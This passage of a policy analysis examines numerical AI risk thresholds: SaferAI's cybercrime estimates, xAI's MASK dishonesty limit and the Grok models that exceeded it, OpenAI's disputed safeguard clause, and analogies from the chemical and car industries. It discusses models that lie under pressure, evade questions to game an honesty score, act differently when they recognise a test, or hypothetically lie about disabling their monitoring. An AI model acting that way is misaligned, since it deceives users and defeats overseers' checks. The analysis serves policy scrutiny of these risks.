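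This exchange also bears on the team's main argument for publishing numbers, which is that they help experts pinpoint where they disagree. In the Delphi study, some experts expected AI to bring in new criminal groups by reducing the skill they need. Others thought the real obstacle was gaining the trust of established criminals, which AI can't help much with. A reader who holds the second view can change the number of groups back to 10, which lowers the $260 million from the simple multiplication to about $215 million. A reader who accepts the highest estimate of 58 groups gets about $1.25 billion. Nobody could do this with a statement that AI "moderately increases" the risk. However, a reader who expects companies to improve their defences has no number to change, so readers can only pinpoint disagreements about factors the team thought to include.

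### Whether the probabilities have a sound basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more fundamental objection in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that a forecaster can work from past frequencies, a theory of how the event comes about, or personal judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable precedents and no established theory, so forecasters have only judgement. Those with a good record on ordinary questions may be no better than anyone else at predicting a unique event, and nobody can check whether they are. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not base policy on such probabilities.

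They were criticising estimates of extinction risk, and their objection applies to only part of SaferAI's work. The baseline for ransom attacks comes largely from how often such attacks have happened, though the records are patchy. The estimates of uplift are judgements, because no data connect a benchmark score with a criminal's chance of success. But researchers can test some of these judgements by comparing how people perform a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such studies take place, which would show whether their experts can predict the results. Such studies are impractical for the most capable attackers, since nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's top hacking unit.

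Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes, is harder to quantify. The danger comes from the AI itself, so there is no baseline without AI, and there are no crime statistics from which to estimate how often a system would try to escape or how much damage it would do. The methodology paper lists loss of control among the risks the method should eventually cover. But when readers of the LessWrong summary raised the subject, the team said it was pursuing "a very different approach" to it, a more qualitative one. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger for loss of control than for cybercrime. Adding both into one figure for total risk would make the cybercrime estimate less trustworthy.

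Biological weapons fall between the two. According to Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti of GovAI started from hypothetical test results in *Dual-use AI capabilities and the risk of bioterrorism* (2025). One was that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimated how much this would increase the probability of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. He and John Halstead made similar estimates for computer worms.

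An experiment with undergraduates is better evidence of uplift than a benchmark score because it measures what people can do with the AI. But the baseline is weaker than for cybercrime because there have been so few attacks. A period without attacks only sets an upper limit on the risk. If the true risk were 6% a year, for example, there would be only about a 5% chance of going 50 years without an attack. Such a record would be evidence against a risk that high, but it would hardly help distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 0.01%.

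Even where data exist, developers may be measuring the wrong thing. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treated Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company inferred it from tests and assigned each model a safety level. Kasirzadeh asked whether the levels reflect the actual risk and whether different assessors would assign the same ones, and identified six problems:

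- Several AI models might cause a catastrophe together even if each is safe alone.
- AI might contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, for instance by setting off an arms race.
- The safety levels have no upper end, and Anthropic had not yet defined the higher ones.
- Anthropic did not justify the figures in its definition of a catastrophe.
- Red-teaming can't cover every possible misuse.
- The policy needs a way to hold developers accountable if they place a dangerous model at too low a level.

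Quantifying risk would help with some of these problems. SaferAI's scenarios include attacks that use any developer's AI, so they partly address the first problem. Kasirzadeh proposed linking developers' financial obligations to the accuracy of their classifications, and a numerical estimate would make accuracy easier to judge. But a limit in dollars needs as much justification as a definition of catastrophe. The SaferAI team also doesn't claim that its method covers slow, indirect harms, such as disruption of the labour market.

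The team's own tests suggest that different assessors might disagree. In earlier work, its simulated experts closely matched one of two groups of human experts, which implies that the two groups differed. A developer that chose its own panel could therefore influence the estimate without falsifying anything.

### Benchmarks that AI models have outgrown

The two benchmarks have aged quickly. Murray and colleagues chose them partly because leading AI models still scored well below the maximum. The results they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that by April 2026, scores were near the maximum on many of the benchmarks for comparing two new models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Cybench can probably no longer distinguish between the strongest models, since leading models had already solved more than half of it six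 months earlier. Scores on BountyBench had much more room to rise.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and both new models then exceeded the faster trend. Even at 4.7 months, capabilities would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026.

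SaferAI's estimates for the best current AI are therefore out of date. The closest substitute is its estimate for an AI model that can solve both benchmarks completely. For the ransom scenario, that estimate ranges from $30 million to $2.9 billion a year, with a most likely value of $196 million. But the method assigns the same risk to every AI model that reaches the top score, even if some are much more capable than others. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning software flaws into working attacks, a difference that the older benchmarks could easily miss. SaferAI's highest estimate may therefore be too low for the strongest models, unless safeguards or better defences compensate for their greater capability.

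The team acknowledges that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its current approach. It said it was working to add harder tests on simulated networks, records of how AI models behave, and reports of real incidents. Newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym could also help. SaferAI does not appear to have published updated figures for the nine scenarios or compared its estimates with losses in 2026.

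According to the methodology paper, one of the ransom models predicts that each group will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. If AI reached that level and the number of attacks barely changed, that would be strong evidence against the risk model. The same evidence might not refute a policy's prediction of a "significant" increase, because the word is vague.

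Changes in total losses would be harder to interpret. A survey the team cites found that companies' average cost of recovering from a ransom attack fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. If costs can almost halve in a year while AI is improving, a doubling caused by AI could easily go unnoticed. Researchers would also need to know which AI models the criminals had used. A year's losses could refute a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage, but probably not of a 2.5-fold increase.

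### Estimating the cost of a disaster in advance

Insurers have the same difficulty because they normally set prices from past losses. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2026) argues that they can still help. The US government already requires them to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks.

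The precedent is the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Carpenter explains in AI Frontiers that policymakers in the early 2000s recognised that past attacks were a poor guide to future ones but still wanted to estimate the risk and insure at least part of it. In 2024 the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a bomb spread contamination across part of a city. The estimates covered damaged property, interrupted business and workers' injury claims in the affected area, and the programme specified some of the assumptions.

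In an AI version, the government might describe an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a large cloud computing company for a week. Each insurer knows which customers it would owe and how much, so the combined estimate could be much better than a guess by nine experts. This is also a closer precedent for deliberate misuse than nuclear power, whose regulators left sabotage out of their numerical goals.

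But the exercise would estimate only the damage from a successful attack, which is one of SaferAI's four factors. Suppose the insurers agreed that the cloud attack would cost them $20 billion. The expected loss would be $20 million a year if such an attack happens once in a thousand years, and $2 billion if it happens once in ten. A government with a limit on expected losses would still not know whether AI developers were within it. Insurers would also count only what they had agreed to cover, which leaves out most of the harm to uninsured people and public services.

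Carpenter has also developed mathematical models of how war games could help insurers price catastrophic AI risk, according to a short AI Frontiers profile, *Daniel Carpenter*. War games let participants respond to each other's moves, so they could be useful for studying those responses, which SaferAI's risk models leave out.

Better records would improve estimates of how often attacks happen. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. Insurers need data on both the frequency and the size of losses, and for AI they have neither. The database would first fill with small, common failures, and data on these could replace guesses about some of the early steps in a risk model. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature,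 and AI models are changing much faster than that.

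## xAI's numerical limit and OpenAI's disputed safeguard clause

SaferAI needed dozens of estimates for a single cyberattack scenario, and advised against basing decisions on the totals. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a much simpler numerical limit, committing to deploy a model only if it lied on fewer than half the questions in an honesty test. About a week later it released a model that lied on 71.9% of them. OpenAI's commitment on safeguards was qualitative, and when the company released a new coding model in February 2026, it and its critics disagreed about whether the commitment applied.

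### The two limits

xAI had first published a framework with the numbers missing. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, the limit for a virology test was "X%", with 15% as an example. The best language models had scored 35.4% on that test in January. The company said it would choose its tests and thresholds in a later version.

In that version, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment":

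- The model's dishonesty rate on a public test called MASK must be less than 1 in 2.
- The answer rate on restricted biology and chemistry questions must be less than 1 in 20. The questions come from an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

xAI planned to add more limits. It set none for cyberattacks, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional.

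MASK consists of 1,000 questions. The tester puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie and records its answer, then asks about the same subject without that pressure to find out what the model believes. An answer counts as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts them. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies, and the honesty score is one minus that rate.

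This means a model can score as honest without telling the truth. Suppose a model lies on 400 of 1,000 questions, answers 200 truthfully and evades the other 400. Its honesty score is 60%. A developer could therefore get under the limit by training the model to evade questions.

### Why these are limits on test scores

A risk threshold specifies a harm and the highest acceptable probability of it. In its framework, xAI was particularly concerned about requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of causing more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But it gave no figure for "non-trivial" and no calculation connecting that harm to the 1-in-20 limit. It described no particular harm for loss of control, the danger that MASK was meant to help with, because it considered such scenarios too speculative to specify.

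The questions in MASK are chosen to elicit lies, so a rate of 49% doesn't mean that users hear a lie half the time. The rate also gives every lie the same weight. A model that repeats false advertising claims whenever a user asks might score 60%, while one that lies about whether it had disabled its own monitoring might score 10%. xAI's limit would block the first model and allow the second, even though the second is far more dangerous.

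A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That may be an overstatement, since a model that readily deceives people is probably harder to control. But xAI had no estimate of how much harder, so it had no reason to choose 50% over 20% or 80%. MASK's developers, in *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, called the test only a first step. xAI itself warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

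The limit on biology and chemistry questions is based on how well a safeguard works, which is more directly related to the danger. It still doesn't settle how much risk remains, because an attacker can ask more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who asked a question in twenty different ways would have a 64% chance of getting at least one.

xAI also didn't specify whether the limit covered users who try to defeat the safeguards. In November 2025 it published error rates for the filter that screens users' questions. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry questions. When the questions came with text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. The model may still refuse a question that the filter lets through, so these are not answer rates. To keep biology answers under 5% in the harder test, however,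 the model would have had to refuse more than three-quarters of the questions that the filter missed. xAI didn't report whether it did.

### Releases under the MASK limit

xAI reports its test results in model cards, short documents that accompany each release. These are the MASK results for four of the models it released while the limit was in force.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
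|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | Yes, on a modified test |

The first result appeared in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework. The company noted that the rate was higher than for its earlier model Grok 4, but didn't mention the limit. It suggested that the rate was higher partly because safety training had taught the model to answer any request that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI expected people to use the model for coding rather than as a general assistant, and concluded that the results "do not currently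 pose serious concerns".

The framework made no exception for coding models. It did allow that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", such as when a model with hacking skills goes only to trusted defenders. xAI didn't invoke this exception. It argued that the test mattered less for this model, which was available to businesses through xAI's programming interface and through other companies' products. In the same card, xAI said it ran the test because people could use the model for general chat.

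Gallagher replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with a coding agent than with a chatbot. An agent runs commands on its own, and programmers rely on its reports of what it has done. But xAI ran MASK without the software that lets the model act as an agent, so the 71.9% doesn't show how often it would lie about its code. xAI could reasonably have decided that MASK was the wrong test for a coding model if it had said so in the framework before it saw the score.

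Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit, when users switched off its reasoning to get faster answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) called the increase interesting and again didn't mention the limit. xAI had found that adding a few sentences telling the model to be truthful reduced the rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. Its framework said that it directly instructed its models not to deceive users, yet the instructions it deployed with Grok 4 Fast included nothing explicit about deception. xAI left developers who needed a truthful model to add the sentences themselves.

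A limit on a test score therefore has to specify the test conditions. The model scored 47% without the extra sentences, but xAI could have reported 21% for the same model by including them.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists a dishonesty rate of 49%, one percentage point under the limit. Gallagher mistakenly gives 49% as the "honesty rate", which was actually 51%. If Gallagher's figure were right, the model could have lied on as many as 51% of the questions and exceeded the limit.

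The margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the test. If a model's true rate were exactly 50%, a 1,000-question test would give a result of 49% or lower about a quarter of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit, xAI would have needed a score of about 47% or less. Grok 4.1 would have passed this stricter rule only with reasoning turned off.

It was also less honest than its predecessor, Grok 4, which had lied on 43% of the questions. xAI could have let the rate of lying rise with each release and stayed within the limit until the rate reached 50%.

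xAI had published both the 50% limit and the 71.9% result, so anyone could see that the result was over the limit. A promise of "acceptable" honesty would have been as open to argument as Anthropic's "unlikely". But xAI published no explanation of why the limit didn't apply, and nobody had the power to demand one.

### How the limit disappeared

In December 2025 xAI (2025) repeated both limits in a new framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a much better rate for the next model, 27%, but on "a modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification. The model also has a mode in which several copies work together. xAI published no MASK result for this mode because the test interfered with the copies' instructions, so outsiders couldn't check this mode against the limit.

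On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the framework again and dropped both numbers. It now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, after reviewing "risk tiers" and adding a safety margin. It doesn't define the tiers, specify the size of the margin, or explain why it removed the limits.

In one respect the new framework is closer to the risk management that Campos asked for in 2023. xAI now promises to model how each danger could lead to harm and to estimate its probability and severity. These estimates may be better than the old framework's numbers, which gave little information about risk but which outsiders could check. However, xAI doesn't promise to publish the estimates, so outsiders may never see them.

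SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under xAI's new trading name, reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on a revised form of the honesty test and calls it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The company had changed the grading so that an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a sensible correction, because a false statement made in an obvious role doesn't deceive anyone. Many of the "lies" in 2025 may also have been harmless, which would make the 71.9% less alarming than it looked. Outsiders can't tell, because the card has no results for the older models under the new grading.

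For the next model, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a rate of 1.90%, nearly three times as high. This would have been irrelevant under the old limit. The company also states that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology is below the "safety thresholds" in its June framework, but the framework contains no such figures, so readers cannot check the claim against it.

The new models would probably have met the old limits. With all its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions, so it answered about 2% and 3%. xAI therefore doesn't seem to have removed the limits to get these models released, though removing them gave it more freedom with later models.

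### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of capability. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it rated "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises, complained that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's law. Gallagher's account comes from the same group, so it presents the critics' side.

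According to Gallagher, the "High" rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model itself. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. It also said it had no robust way to test for this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

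OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its plan after a few steps would struggle to do lasting damage on its own. A human attacker could still use it, but that calls for safeguards against misuse. However, a coding agent may already have access to a company's systems and could do serious harm there in a single session.

The bigger problem is that safeguards may never take effect if they depend on an ability nobody can measure. Critics read the clause as requiring safeguards as soon as a model is rated "High" in cybersecurity, but OpenAI says the model must also have long-range autonomy, which the company couldn't reliably test for. OpenAI treated this second condition as unmet. It could as easily have treated it as met until tests showed otherwise, which would have been more cautious.

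The timing also counts against OpenAI, because the remark on page 29 suggests that the company saw the difficulty when it wrote the safety report. It could have amended the framework before the release and explained the change. Critics might have called the amendment a weakening, but they would have known which rule applied.

### Whether a number would have helped

Both disputes were about which models a company's commitment covered, a question that setting a numerical limit does not resolve. xAI argued that its test mattered less for a coding model, and OpenAI argued that its safeguards were only for autonomous models. Neither company questioned the measurement.

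Adding numerical thresholds to OpenAI's clause would not have resolved the disagreement. If the framework had required safeguards for models that scored above 70% in hacking tests, and had mentioned a 50% threshold for autonomy in the same unclear way, readers would still have disagreed about whether a model had to exceed one threshold or both before safeguards were required. Clearer drafting would have solved this, as would an outside body with the authority to interpret the framework, but Gallagher notes that no such body exists.

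A risk threshold would have changed the argument more, because an estimate can include an ability that nobody has measured. Consider an invented example in which OpenAI accepts at most a 0.1% chance a year that the model causes a severe incident on its own. It puts the chance that the model has long-range autonomy at 30%. Without the extra safeguards, it estimates the annual risk at 1% if the model has this ability and 0.05% if it doesn't:

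0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.05% = 0.335%.

That is more than three times the limit, so the safeguards are necessary even though the model probably isn't autonomous. If OpenAI had instead put the chance of autonomy at 5%, the total would have been 0.0975%, just within the limit. The company could still have reached the answer it preferred, but it would have had to defend the 5% estimate rather than rely on an unclear sentence.

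Numbers help more when people disagree about a matter of degree. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations.

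If Google had defined "material" as a rise of ten percentage points on a named test, the 53-point rise would indisputably have counted. Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous, but Google had promised only to check whether it had. A week later Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects the updated Deep Think had been running on it all along. If so, a numerical trigger would also have shown sooner that the old evaluations were out of date.

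### How twelve frameworks scored

These companies' frameworks are not unusually vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

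The team also calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51% overall, though its score would vary greatly between the four parts of the assessment.

| Part of the assessment | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

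The top score for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance, is the lowest of any category. For full marks, a company would have to state the maximum risk it accepts as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

Stelling and her co-authors offer one explanation for the difference. Companies can copy governance practices from other industries but may still have to develop methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI. This explanation would support the claim that numerical limits are premature, but a company could also get a low score because it prefers not to reveal how much risk it accepts.

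SaferAI's scoring method, like GovAI's approach, expects a company to use a risk model to derive measurable indicators from its risk tolerance. SaferAI wants some indicators to measure the level of risk and others to measure how well the safeguards work. xAI's MASK limit resembles the first kind, and its limit on biology and chemistry questions resembles the second. But xAI had no risk tolerance or risk model behind these indicators, so it couldn't show that either limit was strict enough.

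Stelling and colleagues argue that a published tolerance also gives outsiders a reference point if a company later weakens its standards. xAI's limits served this purpose even though they were only test scores, because readers could see in June 2026 exactly what the company had removed.

The scores need some caution because they measure how closely a framework matches SaferAI's own view of good risk management, and Campos co-wrote the paper. Someone who thinks AI companies shouldn't set a numerical tolerance yet would not mark them down for lacking one. Scoring also involves judgement, although the team published its reasons for all 780 individual scores so others can check them.

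The team assessed whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company can therefore get credit for a limit even if it releases a model that exceeds that limit, as xAI did with Grok Code Fast 1.

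## Why companies may prefer vague commitments

AI companies say little in their frameworks about how much risk they accept, possibly because being vague protects them. They have a reason to promise something, because a general pledge can convince lawmakers that the industry is dealing with the problem and so prevent stricter rules (pre-emption). They also have a reason to keep the promise imprecise, because courts, regulators and journalists can use a written figure for acceptable harm against them (exposure). The chemical and car industries faced both pressures decades before AI companies did.

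### Responsible Care and the threat of regulation

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

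The codes specified more than a hundred management practices but no level of pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

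King and Lenox tested whether the programme made its members pollute less. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 US chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the programme, and they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant's emissions with what would be expected for its size and line of business.

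Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than before.

The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that membership brought no benefit. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

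The study is good evidence that a code without targets or penalties can fail to change behaviour, but King and Lenox didn't measure whether the code kept regulation away. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, mentions the view that the industry acted "to head off an avalanche of regulation". If so, it had limited success. In November 1990, a year after the launch, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cover 189 toxic air pollutants and to make chemical plants plan for accidental releases. The law might have been stricter without Responsible Care, but nobody can test that.

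In 2000, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model of how pre-emption could work. Because campaigners have to spend time and money to win a law, an industry can avoid one by cleaning up just enough that the campaign is no longer worth the effort. Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth $100 million, and winning it would cost campaigners $30 million. Voluntary improvements worth slightly more than $70 million would be enough to stop the campaign. The public would lose nothing, because a law would also have left it with $70 million after the cost of the campaign. The economists found some support for the model in US data, since toxic emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups.

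This bargain works for the public only if campaigners can tell how much the industry has improved. If a vague pledge makes them believe companies have made $70 million of improvements when they have made only $10 million, they end their campaign and the public is $60 million worse off. King and Lenox called this danger a "smoke screen", because membership of a programme makes good and bad companies look alike. They also noted that a trade association can protect its members "by working to influence perception rather than the problem itself".

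They thought outside checks could prevent this. The US nuclear operators' association assessed its own members and twice passed an assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Responsible Care later moved towards outside checks too. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme "with third-party verification". King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report said his work with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise. That is encouraging, but King is not a neutral judge of his own influence, and adding auditors doesn't prove that emissions then fell faster.

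### What Ford and General Motors calculated

The best-known example of exposure is a calculation Ford made in 1973. Its staff estimated that preventing fuel leaks in rollovers would cost $11 a vehicle, or about $137 million for 12.5 million cars and light trucks. They expected the change to prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burn injuries a year. They valued this at about $50 million, counting each death at $200,000, so by their calculation the change wasn't worth making.

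Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the document notorious. The magazine claimed that Ford had waited eight years to improve the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision, because a cost-benefit analysis had shown that improving it wouldn't be profitable. Many people still believe Ford calculated that paying victims would be cheaper than fixing the car.

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in a 1991 article, which the legal blog Overlawyered summarises. The calculation covered rollovers in American cars generally, not rear-end collisions in the Pinto, and it did not consider Ford's legal liability. Ford prepared it for the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to argue against a proposed rule, when the Pinto had already been on sale for more than two years. The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA.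 The correction does not mean the car was safe, and NHTSA found its fuel system defective in 1978. The misreading has lasted, however, and MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, an academic comment on jury research, also described the analysis as Ford's reason for rejecting an $11 change to each Pinto.

In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who had suffered severe burns in a Ford Pinto. Punitive damages punish a company rather than compensate its victim. The judge reduced the sum to $3.5 million.

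General Motors had a similar document. In 1973 one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, estimated that preventing all deaths from fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He valued a life at $200,000 but added that "it is really impossible to put a value on human life". Lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu compared the $2.20 with the $8.59 they said it would have cost to move the fuel tank to a safer place. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded their clients $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and one juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

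The economist W. Kip Viscusi, in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), thought the trouble was that GM's number was too low. Economists usually value safety by how much people demand for accepting small risks. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $700 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, they collectively receive $7 million for one expected death. That was about the accepted value of a life in such calculations at the time of the trial. With 55 deaths a year and 5 million new cars, the two values give:

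55 × $200,000 ÷ 5 million = $2.20 per car

55 × $7 million ÷ 5 million = $77 per car

With the second value, moving the tank was clearly worth $8.59. Viscusi could show this because Ivey had written down his assumptions, though doing so also made the document very damaging in court. If GM had merely called the risk "acceptable", an outsider would have had no calculation to correct.

These verdicts can't show how much the documents mattered, because the jurors also heard about terrible injuries and a dangerous design and might have punished the companies anyway.

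### Mock jurors and explicit risk analysis

Viscusi tried to isolate the effect with two experiments on almost 700 Americans eligible for jury service. Each participant read about a car company that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical design, or $4 million per life. The company hadn't done so, and people had died. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants then received standard legal instructions and decided whether the company should also pay punitive damages, and how much. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision.

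| How the company decided | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Without a risk analysis, believing the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| With an analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| With an analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as NHTSA did | No lower | $10 million |
| Without using an analysis that a staff engineer had made | 89% | $3 million |
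| With an analysis, explaining that similar ones had led to safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The third company behaved best by the regulator's standard. It valued the ten lives at $30 million, so the $40 million change failed the test NHTSA would have applied. Yet its median penalty was ten times that of the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspected that the value of $3 million per life served as an anchor, which jurors felt they had to exceed to send a message.

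The experiments support exposure as a reason, with some qualifications. Even though the first company had refused to analyse the risk, 85% of participants still wanted to punish it. Refusing only made the penalty smaller, and the last company got the same median penalty by explaining what its analyses were for. The participants also responded individually to a short written story, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate together, and a judge may cut their award. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges were less prone to mistaken beliefs about risk than mock jurors.

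The wider research is also contentious. Vidmar, a law professor at Duke, disputed the claims in a book of jury studies that Viscusi co-wrote. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on this research because Exxon, a party to the case, had partly funded it.

Viscusi thought such penalties had taught car companies to stop analysing risk. In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars because of a faulty ignition switch, and it then attributed 13 deaths to the fault. There was no mention of a safety analysis of the switch in GM's 315-page internal investigation, and the company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Using the government's 2013 figure for the value of a life, Viscusi valued the 13 lives at $118 million. This was more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall, so a simple calculation would have favoured fixing the switch. Viscusi acknowledged that nobody knew whether fear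 of lawsuits had caused GM's silence about the risk.

### Exposure for AI companies

An AI company that published a risk threshold would face the same danger. Suppose it announced that it would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people. That is one expected death a year, which the model's benefits might outweigh. But if the attack happened, a lawyer could tell the jury that the company had decided in advance that a thousand deaths were acceptable. A promise to keep the risk "low" would be harder to use this way.

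Leaving a risk estimate out of a published framework would protect a company only to a limited extent. The GM document was internal, and lawyers obtained it anyway. A company may have to hand over private estimates in a lawsuit, where their secrecy could make them look worse. Companies therefore have a reason not to estimate their risks at all, which is more dangerous than keeping the estimates unpublished.

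Commitments can also create liability even when they contain no numbers. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts judge negligence partly by what similar companies do. If most developers adopt a safeguard, a developer that doesn't will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. This gives companies some reason to be vague about safeguards as well as about risk. But a specific commitment can also help a defendant, because a company that met a demanding industry standard can cite its compliance as evidence of care.

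Precise commitments also increase a company's exposure to regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and a broken promise is easier to prove when it is precise. xAI had clearly exceeded its limit on dishonesty, whereas OpenAI could argue about what its safeguard clause meant. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

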